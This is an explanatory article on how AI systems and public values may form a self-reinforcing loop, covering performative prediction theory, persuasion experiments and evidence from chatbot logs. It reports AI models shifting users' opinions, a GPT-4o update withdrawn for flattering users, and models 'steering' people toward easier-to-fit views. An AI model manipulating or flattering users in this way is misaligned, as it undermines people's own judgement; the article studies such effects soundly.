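# Self-confirming alignment targets: when AI and society settle on values that reproduce themselves

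## What does it mean for an alignment target to confirm itself?

An *alignment target* is the set of values, preferences or principles that developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) system to serve. Developers commonly base it on which answers paid raters or members of the public say they prefer. The system then advises and informs a great many people, and it may change what they value. If it does, the preferences that developers collect for the next system partly reflect the influence of the earlier one. An alignment target confirms itself when a system passes on certain values, people come to express them, and the next system learns them from those people.

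### Two turns of the loop

In a hypothetical example, people give privacy an average weight of 60 against convenience, on a scale from 0 to 100. A developer trains a model on people's answers, but the respondents happen to be unusually relaxed about their data, so the model's advice on app permissions and medical records reflects a weight of only 40. People who use the model move a quarter of the way toward its advice, which brings the public average to 55. The developer then retrains the model, and its weight becomes 47.5, halfway between its old value and the new public average. In the second round, the public moves to about 53.1 and the model to about 50.3. The gap between them, which began at 20 points, is now under 3. It keeps shrinking by the same proportion each round, and both converge on 52.

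Once the public and the model both reach 52, neither changes. People get advice that matches their view, and the developer finds that the public agrees with the model. Yet the value of 52 resulted from a sampling accident and two rates of drift. If the first respondents had been unusually guarded, so that the first model started at 80, the same public would have settled at 68 under the same rates of drift, and the developer would have found agreement there too.

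The privacy example simplifies the equations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). In that paper's model, each person has an assistant that estimates their values as a running average of their past values, and the person's values drift toward that estimate. Three other things also influence the person's values: random exploration, the average view of their neighbours, and learning from an environment in which some values work better than others. The privacy example omits the environment, so nothing outside the loop constrains the outcome. How strongly real AI systems change people's opinions is an empirical question.

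A *value profile* is the pattern of values that a population holds, or that a model expresses, at a given time. Here it is a single number, though a realistic one would have many dimensions. *The loop* is the cycle of learning from people, influencing them and learning from them again. A *fixed point*, or resting point, is a state that one more turn of the loop leaves unchanged. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the loop ends there. Very different starting states can share a basin. For example, a public at 40 whose first model stood at 70 would also end at 52. An observer who saw only the end state could not tell whether the public's concern for privacy had risen or fallen.

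Checking that the model satisfies people's preferences does not help either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system that respects people and one that wins their agreement by shaping what they want can both pass this check.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The idea predates machine learning. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) told a parable about a sound bank in 1932 that fails within two days because depositors hear that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes behaviour that makes the definition come true. Unlike a prediction about the orbit of Halley's comet, a rumour about a bank can affect what it describes.

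Merton was mainly concerned with the evidence that a self-fulfilling prophecy creates. White trade unionists of the time kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that these workers were strikebreakers, and could point to Black strikebreakers as proof. Merton argued that exclusion led Black workers to break strikes by closing off most other jobs. Where unions had admitted Black workers, Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared. The unionists' observations may have been accurate, but they had the causes backwards. Merton called the result "a reign of error", because the prophet can cite what actually happened as proof of having been right.

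*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) refines Merton's definition in two ways that are important for values. Merton required the initial belief to be false, but sometimes there is no clear fact beforehand for it to contradict. Biggs therefore includes beliefs that are false *or arbitrary*, where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. The weight of 52 is arbitrary in this sense. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved think reality produced their belief, when their belief produced the reality. British drivers know that they keep left because other drivers do, so Biggs counts this as a convention, not a self-fulfilling prophecy. A public that thinks its AI has simply learned its values is in the position of the depositors, while one that understands where its values came from is closer to the drivers.

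Merton described the opposite case in a footnote, where a "suicidal prophecy" changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that reports an empty road and so leads drivers to fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that such reactions make economic forecasting impossible, because a forecaster who corrects for the public's reaction provokes a new one, without end.

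Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Their authors asked whether someone could publish a forecast that would still come true after people had reacted to it. Herbert Simon looked at election forecasts, which may lead voters to support the leader or the underdog. He had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, as Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani looked at prices.

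They showed that a self-confirming forecast exists if the reaction is continuous, which means that a slightly different forecast leads to only a slightly different result. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 per cent or higher than a forecast of 100 per cent. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the result starts at or above it and finishes at or below it. Since the result never jumps, it must equal the forecast at some point, and that forecast is true even though everyone has read it. For example, if an underdog effect makes the result equal to 70 minus 0.4 times the forecast, a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. In symbols, with $P$ for the forecast and $R$ for the reaction, the forecaster needs a $P$ for which $R(P) = P$.

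This guarantees that at least one such forecast exists, but there may be several. With a strong enough bandwagon effect, a forecast of 30 and a forecast of 70 might each come true if published, and the pollster's choice between them would then help decide the election.

The theorem shows that a correct forecast can exist, but not that a forecaster can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know the public's whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) corrected the philosopher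 Roger Buck, who had taken their theorem to mean that a series of adjusted forecasts would eventually arrive at a correct one. A line of retrained AI models is also a series of adjusted forecasts, so a resting point can exist without retraining ever reaching it.

One result from Palacio-Vera's own model bears directly on shared values. The model contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes a public forecast, it can come true because the forecaster is credible, even where no private forecast (one the forecaster keeps to himself) could have been correct.

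### Performative prediction

Standard machine-learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that models cannot affect. In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt dropped that assumption and introduced a framework called *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophical term "performative utterance", which means speech that performs an act, such as making a promise. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, clinicians withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

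Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The framework is based on the *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}$, which assigns to each $\theta$ the distribution of data, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, that appears once people are using that model. In the privacy case, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of answers people give after living with model $\theta$. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model fits a data point $z$. Let $L(\theta,\phi)$ be the average of $\ell(z;\theta)$ over $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$, the data that model $\phi$ produces.

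Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, set the two central definitions side by side. A model $\theta_{PS}$ is *performatively stable* if no other model fits the data from its own deployment better:

$$L(\theta_{PS},\theta_{PS}) \;\le\; L(\theta,\theta_{PS}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

A model $\theta_{PO}$ is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce:

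$$L(\theta_{PO},\theta_{PO}) \;\le\; L(\theta,\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The formulas differ in the second entry on the right-hand side, which is the model whose deployment produces the data. Under stability, every alternative model is evaluated on data shaped by the model currently deployed, while under optimality, each alternative is evaluated on the data that would exist if developers had deployed it instead. A stable model is therefore a fixed point of retraining, meaning that if developers deploy it and retrain on the resulting data, they get the same model back.

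The standard small example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. To apply it to privacy, suppose half the population leans toward strict settings and half leans away from them. A model forecasts that people in the first half choose strict settings with probability $0.5+\theta$, and people in the second half with probability $0.5-\theta$. Without the forecast's influence, the true probabilities would be 0.7 and 0.3. But the forecast also determines which settings the software suggests, and this changes the true probabilities to $0.7+0.2\theta$ and $0.3-0.2\theta$. The loss is the average squared difference between the forecast and each person's choice, counting a strict choice as 1 and a lax one as 0.

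Retraining replaces $\theta$ with $0.2+0.2\theta$, which converges to $\theta = 0.25$. There the model forecasts that 75 per cent of the stricter half will choose strict settings, exactly 75 per cent do, and the loss is 0.1875. At $\theta = 1/3$, the forecast is 83 per cent and the actual share about 77 per cent, yet the loss is lower, about 0.1833. This is the performative optimum. The more extreme forecast makes people within each half more alike and so easier to predict, which outweighs its inaccuracy. Retraining would undo the gain, because the next model would fit the new data at about 0.267 and later ones would move back toward 0.25. More generally, if retraining replaces $\theta$ with $\mu+\varepsilon\theta$, where $\mu$ is people's natural lean and $\varepsilon$ is the forecast's pull on them, the stable model is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$,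 and the two coincide only when the forecast has no influence.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the loss *learning*, which fits the data as they are, and *steering*, which moves the data to where they are easier to fit. The optimal model in the example achieves the lowest loss by steering the two halves of the population further apart, so calling a model "optimal" here is not a moral judgment. If an alignment target is scored on agreement with the public, the performative optimum may simply be the model that makes the public easiest to agree with.

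A stable predictor can be as far from optimal as possible. Perdomo proves that a predictor can match the outcomes it produces under every bounded statistical test, which makes it stable, and still have the highest loss of any predictor when each is scored on the data it would produce. In an extreme case, where every forecast probability becomes the true one, all forecasts come true exactly, but they differ in loss. A forecast of 50 per cent makes people's outcomes as unpredictable as coin flips and has the highest loss of any forecast, while a forecast of 100 per cent is never wrong.

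It is easy to verify from inside the loop that a model is stable, but hard to verify that it is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe checking stability by collecting current data, fitting the best model to them, and seeing whether it beats the one in use. But current data don't show how a different model would have fared after deployment, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

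Some loops have no stable model. In an example that Farina and Perdomo take from the 2020 work, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast exceeds one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining yields 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The jump at one half breaks the continuity that the 1954 argument relied on. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarises the standard guarantees that retraining will settle, which require the data to respond only weakly to the model.

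Researchers have already applied these definitions to the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If developers repeat the process on new outputs, each reward model affects the data used to train the next. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies performative stability to this cycle and warns that convergence is not guaranteed, since a small change in the reward model can greatly change the language model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) finds that a short-sighted version of the procedure converges to a misaligned equilibrium, and compares this to reaching stability without optimality. In both papers, the data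 change because the model's outputs change. In the loop between AI and society, the values of the people judging those outputs also change.

### Stable, endorsed and correct

Suppose the public and its AI have settled on a weight of 52 for privacy. This value profile is *stable* because another turn of the loop would not change it. It is very likely *endorsed* as well, since most people, if asked, would say that privacy gets about the right weight. It is *correct* only if the facts and reasons that bear on privacy, apart from any influence of the loop, support that weight.

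A target can easily have one of these properties without the others. Halfway through the process, the public may be content with a weight of 55 even though its view is still changing. People can keep following a norm that few of them like because everyone else follows it. And the original weight of 60 may have been correct even though the loop moved away from it. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even as both become poorly matched to their environment. In their model, reliance depends only on this agreement, so the mismatch does not reduce it.

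A low weight on privacy has consequences, such as blackmail or leaked medical records, that people can suffer whatever they have come to think about privacy. To that extent, 52 can be right or wrong whether or not people accept it, just as the bank was solvent or insolvent before anyone formed a queue. Some values may have no correctness of this kind and instead be conventions, like driving on the left, which is right wherever people follow it.

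The stability and endorsement of a target may not show that it is correct. In the privacy example, they don't help us choose between 52 and 68, because the loop would have made either value stable and endorsed.

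## Do AI systems and public values influence each other strongly enough to form a loop?

In the privacy example, people moved a quarter of the way toward the model's advice in each round, and the developer trained the next model on their new views. A real loop needs both steps. People's values must change in response to a model, and enough people must change in the same direction, for long enough, to affect the data used to train a later model. Researchers have run many experiments on the first step, but the second takes place mostly inside AI companies, where outsiders can't measure it.

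### Opinions on single issues

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society while a language model suggested text that favored one side. Tomašev and colleagues cite the result as evidence that writing with an opinionated model shifts people's views.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In the first, people wrote a short essay on standardised testing while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it. Their opinions ended up closer to the model's side than those of people who wrote alone, even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The second experiment covered topics such as fracking and the death penalty. The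 researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote, and again found a shift toward the model's side. Telling participants that the suggestions were biased, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of writing, which left people less room to come up with their own ideas. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

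Chatbots can argue back, which makes them more persuasive than fixed text. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) changed opinions on policies such as a carbon tax just by having 4,829 people read AI-written messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour too.

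In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to prepare for text conversations with members of the public. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, so a model may be able to move opinion in a wrong direction as easily as in a right one.

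In these experiments, the researchers chose which side the model took. The results show what a model can do when it is assigned a side, but average opinion might not move if chatbots argue for both sides equally often. For a loop to form, many users must encounter the same slant, whether or not anyone intended it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) found that models from different families add similar slants when they edit people's posts.

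An AI system may be less persuasive when its bias is obvious. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. But people often don't notice bias. Most participants in Williams-Ceci's study thought the slanted suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

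### Values

Psychologists define values as broad goals, such as security, achievement or care for others, that guide a person's choices across many situations. An opinion about fracking is too narrow to be a value in this sense. A person's ranking of these goals normally changes over years, and few experiments have tested whether AI can change it.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness if it was below. The ratings moved toward the chatbot's position and had not moved back two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

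The paper's title is broader than what the experiment tested. Participants rated the same acts they had discussed, and their views on punishment changed much less consistently. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but the sample is small, and only 26 people contributed to the result on stricter judgments.

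Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly. They had 200 US adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After each one, participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers had told the models not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

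The conversations nevertheless shifted people's priorities toward personal goals, mainly achievement and power, and away from social ones. All three models moved people in almost the same direction, and a loop requires this kind of unintended, shared influence. But the shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, and people's rankings of values did not become more alike. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from spending more time on the problem.

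| Study | Participants | Change right afterwards | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and others, described by Dolan | 2,582 in two experiments | Nearly 0.5 points on a 5-point scale in the first | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | About 9 to 12 points out of 100 for the most advanced models | 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2,782 at follow-up | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
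| Teng and colleagues | 53 | 0.5 points more lenient or 1.25 stricter on a 9-point scale | 0.7 and 1.5 points after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | 200 | 0.31 to 0.43 points on a 6-point scale | Near zero by the next task |

Effects on immigration attitudes faded more slowly. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot that argued for immigrants' access to public benefits moved opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points remained after five weeks. A video of a human advocate had almost as large an effect at both times, so lasting effects like this are not unique to AI.

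All these figures come from experiments that lasted one or a few short sessions, so they don't show the effect of months of ordinary use. Daily use of an assistant might renew a shift before it fades, or people might get used to the assistant's arguments and stop responding to them.

### How public attitudes enter a model

Public attitudes reach a model by several routes, and these differ in how soon they pick up a change.

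Changes in public values usually reach AI systems most slowly through *pretraining*, in which developers train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text from websites, books and forums. The model learns which views people express, in which contexts and how often, so people who write a lot in public influence it more than people who don't. If attitudes change, people first have to write down their new views. Developers then have to collect and filter the text and train a model on it, which can take many months. Most of the older text stays in the collection and dilutes the effect of the new text.

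AI writing assistance can make a model's views look like public opinion even if nobody changes their mind. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals and AI models turned these into paragraphs. When invited to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, participants changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, mostly slightly. If people post such paragraphs online, a developer who collects them will record the model's wording and emphasis as human opinion.

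After pretraining, developers adjust the model with preference comparisons, as in RLHF. The developer selects the raters and usually gives them written guidelines, and both steps filter the public attitudes that reach the model. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that raters from different cultures disagree widely and that standard training methods narrow the range of views a model expresses. A new round of comparisons can take weeks rather than years. The raters may have used AI themselves, but Qiu, He and colleagues point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that current methods treat raters' feedback as if no model could have influenced it.

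Developers can also learn from users through thumbs-up buttons or signs that a person was satisfied with an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users, and said that a new training signal based on user ratings had probably contributed. User feedback is the quickest way for public values to influence a model, and users give it right after reading the model's answers. A shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found would not show up in a poll the next day, but it could still affect a rating that the user gives during the conversation. Short-lived changes in values might therefore enter training even though they hardly affect how people live.

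Public consultation, by contrast, asks people for their considered views, so a passing shift in public values would matter little. A lasting shift would influence the model and have the authority of a public vote. In 2023, Anthropic invited about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. Developers have consulted the public this way only occasionally.

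The time the loop takes to complete one cycle varies. The versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Qiu and colleagues studied are dated March 2023, June 2023 and January 2024, so the gaps between them were three and a half months and over seven months. In the persuasion experiments, roughly two fifths of an effect remained after one month and a seventh after five to ten months. At that rate, most of a single conversation's effect on someone's opinion would have faded before the next version appeared, unless the person had kept talking to the model. The developer could also have collected feedback before the effect faded.

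### Evidence from real conversations

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a complete small loop in the laboratory. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and an algorithm trained on such judgments picked up their slight bias. Other participants then saw the algorithm's answers. They changed their own answers in about 33 per cent of the cases where it disagreed with them, and became more biased as a result. But judging faces for a few seconds is very different from holding a value, so the result may not extend to values.

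Besides building a formal model and a simulation, Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in ordinary use. They used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year with versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a public website. They reasoned that if each new version learns from people influenced by earlier versions and passes their ideas on, then users' messages should become less varied, and variety should fall faster when a new version arrives.

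To measure variety, they had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, over five million in all, and arranged these in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Suppose we draw two concepts, $u$ and $v$, at random from users' messages. Let $|T|$ be the number of concepts in the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ the number on the smallest branch that contains both. *Lineage diversity* is then

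$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs. The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of a thousand.

The formula is very sensitive to repetition because it averages before taking the logarithm. In the same tree, the score also falls to about 0.5 if one pair in a thousand is identical and the rest are unrelated. So a modest rise in the number of people asking about exactly the same thing can look like a broad narrowing of ideas.

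Qiu and colleagues fitted separate curves to the periods before and after each version change to test whether the trend in diversity bent sharply at that date. They had enough data for three changes, one in GPT-4 and two in GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three. But the result for the second GPT-3.5 Turbo change was fragile, because it was not statistically significant on several other measures, and on one of them the trend turned upward.

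Over the whole year, the variety of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also rose with use among less active users and fell among heavy ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that newcomers gradually discover more things to do with a chatbot, and that people who find it unhelpful leave. Whatever the reason, a loop that steadily narrowed public values should have reduced variety among users of both models.

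The downward bends could also have appeared because different people were using the site. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users and compared each person with their own earlier behaviour. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance. Each comparison covered fewer than 300 people, so a change of users may still explain part of the bends.

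People may also have used the site for different purposes. Some ran automated jobs through it, and Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations whose openings matched those of more than 75 others. Putting these back strengthened the evidence for their hypotheses, so bulk use can evidently produce the same pattern as a loop, and the filter would have missed smaller batches. Users may also have moved certain tasks from one model to the other. News may have played a part too, since an election or a war can turn many conversations to one subject overnight.

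The hardest alternative explanation to exclude is that the new model itself changed what users wrote. Users' messages are partly replies to what the chatbot has just written, so a version that answers differently will get different replies. The trend would then change on the release date even if the developer had trained the version on no new data. Qiu and colleagues assume that each version learned from newer human data, but they could not observe this. OpenAI's documentation gave September 2021 as the end of the training data for every version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so any more recent human influence must have come through later adjustments.

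Concepts are also a poor stand-in for values. Two people with opposite views on abortion may both mention it, and a student may ask about it only for an essay. So the variety of concepts can shrink while people disagree as much as ever. Qiu and colleagues describe their results as early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

### The weakest link

Experiments have established that AI influences people. The effect on opinions about single issues is substantial, and a trace of it can last for months, but the best evidence of an effect on broad values is a shift that faded within minutes. It is equally clear that developers train models on what people write and prefer. The evidence is weakest for the claim that AI-influenced values survive this training and reappear in a later model, which is an inference from the other two findings.

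A developer could test for the loop by giving a random half of its users a model with a slight, harmless bias, collecting feedback from both halves in the usual way, and training a new model on each set. If only the model trained on the first half's feedback had the bias, that would suggest that the original model had influenced its users and that their feedback had passed the influence on to the new model. Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are well placed to run randomised studies of the loop, because they control the chatbots and hold long records of how people use them.

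## When does repeated retraining settle, and what determines where?

Nobody has yet measured how much of a model's influence on people's values carries over into later models. But mathematical models of retraining show what would happen if that influence were weak or strong, including whether repeated retraining would settle and at which values.

### Weak influence

In the coin example, retraining replaced $\theta$ with $0.2+0.2\theta$. If two developers started with different models, the gap between them would shrink to a fifth of its size in each round, and both would end at 0.25. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a general version of this result in the 2020 paper that introduced performative prediction. It depends on three quantities:

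- *Sensitivity*, $\varepsilon$, is the most that the data can change when the model changes by one unit. The change in the data is the least work it would take to reshape one dataset into the other, counting how much has to move and how far.
- *Smoothness*, $\beta$, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data change by one unit.
- *Strong convexity*, $\gamma$, is the least curvature of the loss. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a larger $\gamma$ means steeper sides.

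Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that a developer gets by retraining on the data that model $\theta$ produces. Then for any two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

If the model changes by one unit, the data change by at most $\varepsilon$, which tilts the bowl by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. Tilting a bowl moves its lowest point less if the sides are steep, so the best model moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When this ratio is below one, retraining is a *contraction*, which means it brings any two models closer together. There can then be only one stable model, because retraining would not change the distance between two stable models. Repeated retraining converges to this stable model from any starting model.

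Convergence can still be slow. At a ratio of 0.5, seven rounds are enough to remove 99 per cent of the initial distance. At 0.9 it can take 44 rounds, or 22 years for a developer that retrains twice a year.

The theorem also assumes that the developer sees all the data. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that if a developer uses a fixed number of samples in each round, the model never stops fluctuating around the stable point. In the paper's example, if nine tenths of each change in the model comes back in the data, the fluctuations are about 2.3 times as large as the sampling error of a single round.

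If any one of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose the loss is the model's value multiplied by the value in the data, with the model's value between −1 and 1. This loss is a straight line, not bowl-shaped, so the best model is always at the end of the range on the opposite side of zero from the data. If people follow the model even slightly, a positive model produces slightly positive data, and retraining moves the model to −1. The data then become slightly negative, and the next retraining moves the model to 1.

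The theorem also fails if a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in what people do. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In an extreme case, students graduate if they get help and drop out if they don't, and the school helps them only when the forecast is 50 per cent or lower. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent, like the first section's example with no stable model.

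If people react strongly but without such jumps, a stable model exists under mild conditions, but it can be extremely hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists doubt that there is an efficient way to do this. The problem can be this hard even when the ratio is only slightly above one, the loss is a simple squared error and people react in proportion to the model. Any method that works by repeatedly fitting models to data needs exponentially many fits in the worst case.

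The hard cases involve many interacting dimensions, each with a fixed range, and a real loop may be much easier.

### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by allowing the developer to use several models at once. In a *mixture*, each prediction comes from a model drawn at random from a set. A mixture $\mu$ is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces:

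$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,L(\theta,\theta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,L(\theta',\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta'$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}$ is the average over the models in the mixture, and $L(\theta',\theta)$ is, as before, the average loss of model $\theta'$ on the data that model $\theta$ produces.

Their theorem applies to *no-regret* learning methods. A method's regret after a number of rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best over those rounds. A method is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever data arrive. Common examples are gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each new piece of data, and retraining on the data from all past rounds, provided that the loss is strongly convex. If such a method produces $T$ models, their equal-weight mixture is stable, with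 an error no larger than the average regret.

The proof relies on the fact that each round's data come from the model in use at the time. The method's average loss over all rounds is therefore the left-hand side of the formula, apart from sampling noise that averages out. The right-hand side is the average loss of any fixed model on the same data. Having no regret means the left-hand side can exceed the right-hand side only by an amount that shrinks toward zero.

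In the school example, a developer who retrains on all past students gets forecasts of 0, 100, 50, 67, 50 and 60 per cent, and later forecasts approach 50 per cent. The school helps every second group, so half of all students graduate. No fixed forecast would have fitted this history better than 50 per cent. But if the school used a forecast of 50 per cent every time, it would help everyone and everyone would graduate, so that forecast is not stable by itself.

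The theorem makes no assumption about how people react. They may adopt the model's values, reject them, or change their minds abruptly at some threshold. One extension covers data that depend on every model people have used so far. This describes values better, because people don't forget an old assistant when a new one arrives. Another extension covers several developers whose models influence the same public.

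So values need not be special for retraining to settle on them. One public might absorb its AI's prejudices while another corrects its AI's mistakes, and a no-regret method would reach a stable mixture in both cases. No other model would then fit the data better, but this results from how the method learns and is very little evidence about the values.

This stability is weaker than settling on one model, because it concerns averages over the whole history, and the newest model may still be changing. The theorem also has developers draw at random from old models, whereas they usually release the newest one to everyone. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) greatly reduces the number of models that a developer has to release, but in the worst case this number still grows with the number of parameters, and large language models have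 billions. The paper also proves that when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is at most one, averaging the models in a suitable stable mixture gives a single stable model.

Retraining can converge to a stable model with the highest possible loss, like the one described in the first section. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which the data always equal a fixed fraction of the model's value $\theta$, say $0.75\theta$. The loss is $\theta^2/2$ minus the product of $\theta$ and the data. Each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so $\theta$ converges to 0. But a model's loss on the data it produces is $-\theta^2/4$, which is highest at 0, so every round increases the loss.

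### The stable signal

To work out where a loop settles, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* uses a simpler model. Its author, Moritz Hardt, splits what people express into two parts. The *stable signal*, $s$, does not depend on the deployed model. The rest is the deployed model's own value $m$ multiplied by the *feedback strength*, $b$. Retraining sets the next model equal to what people express:

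$$m_{\text{next}} = s + b\,m$$

The resting point is therefore $m = s/(1-b)$. As long as $b$ is between 0 and 1, each round multiplies the distance to this point by $b$.

Suppose we measure concern for privacy on a scale from 0 to 1. People's own experience of leaks and blackmail contributes a stable signal of 0.2, and the feedback strength is 0.75.

| Round | First model at 0 | First model at 1 |
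|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model settles at 0.8 from any starting value, four times the independent signal of 0.2. Each round adds 0.2 from the signal and carries over three quarters of the model's previous value, so the total approaches 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.1125 and so on. At the end, the public and the model agree perfectly, although people would express only 0.2 if the model contributed nothing.

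The outcome here doesn't depend on the first model, unlike in the first section's privacy example, where nothing outside the loop influenced the result. That example corresponds to $s=0$ and $b=1$, where each new model equals the previous one, so every state is a resting point. If $b=1$ but $s$ is positive, there is no resting point, and the model's value grows by $s$ each round until it reaches the end of the scale.

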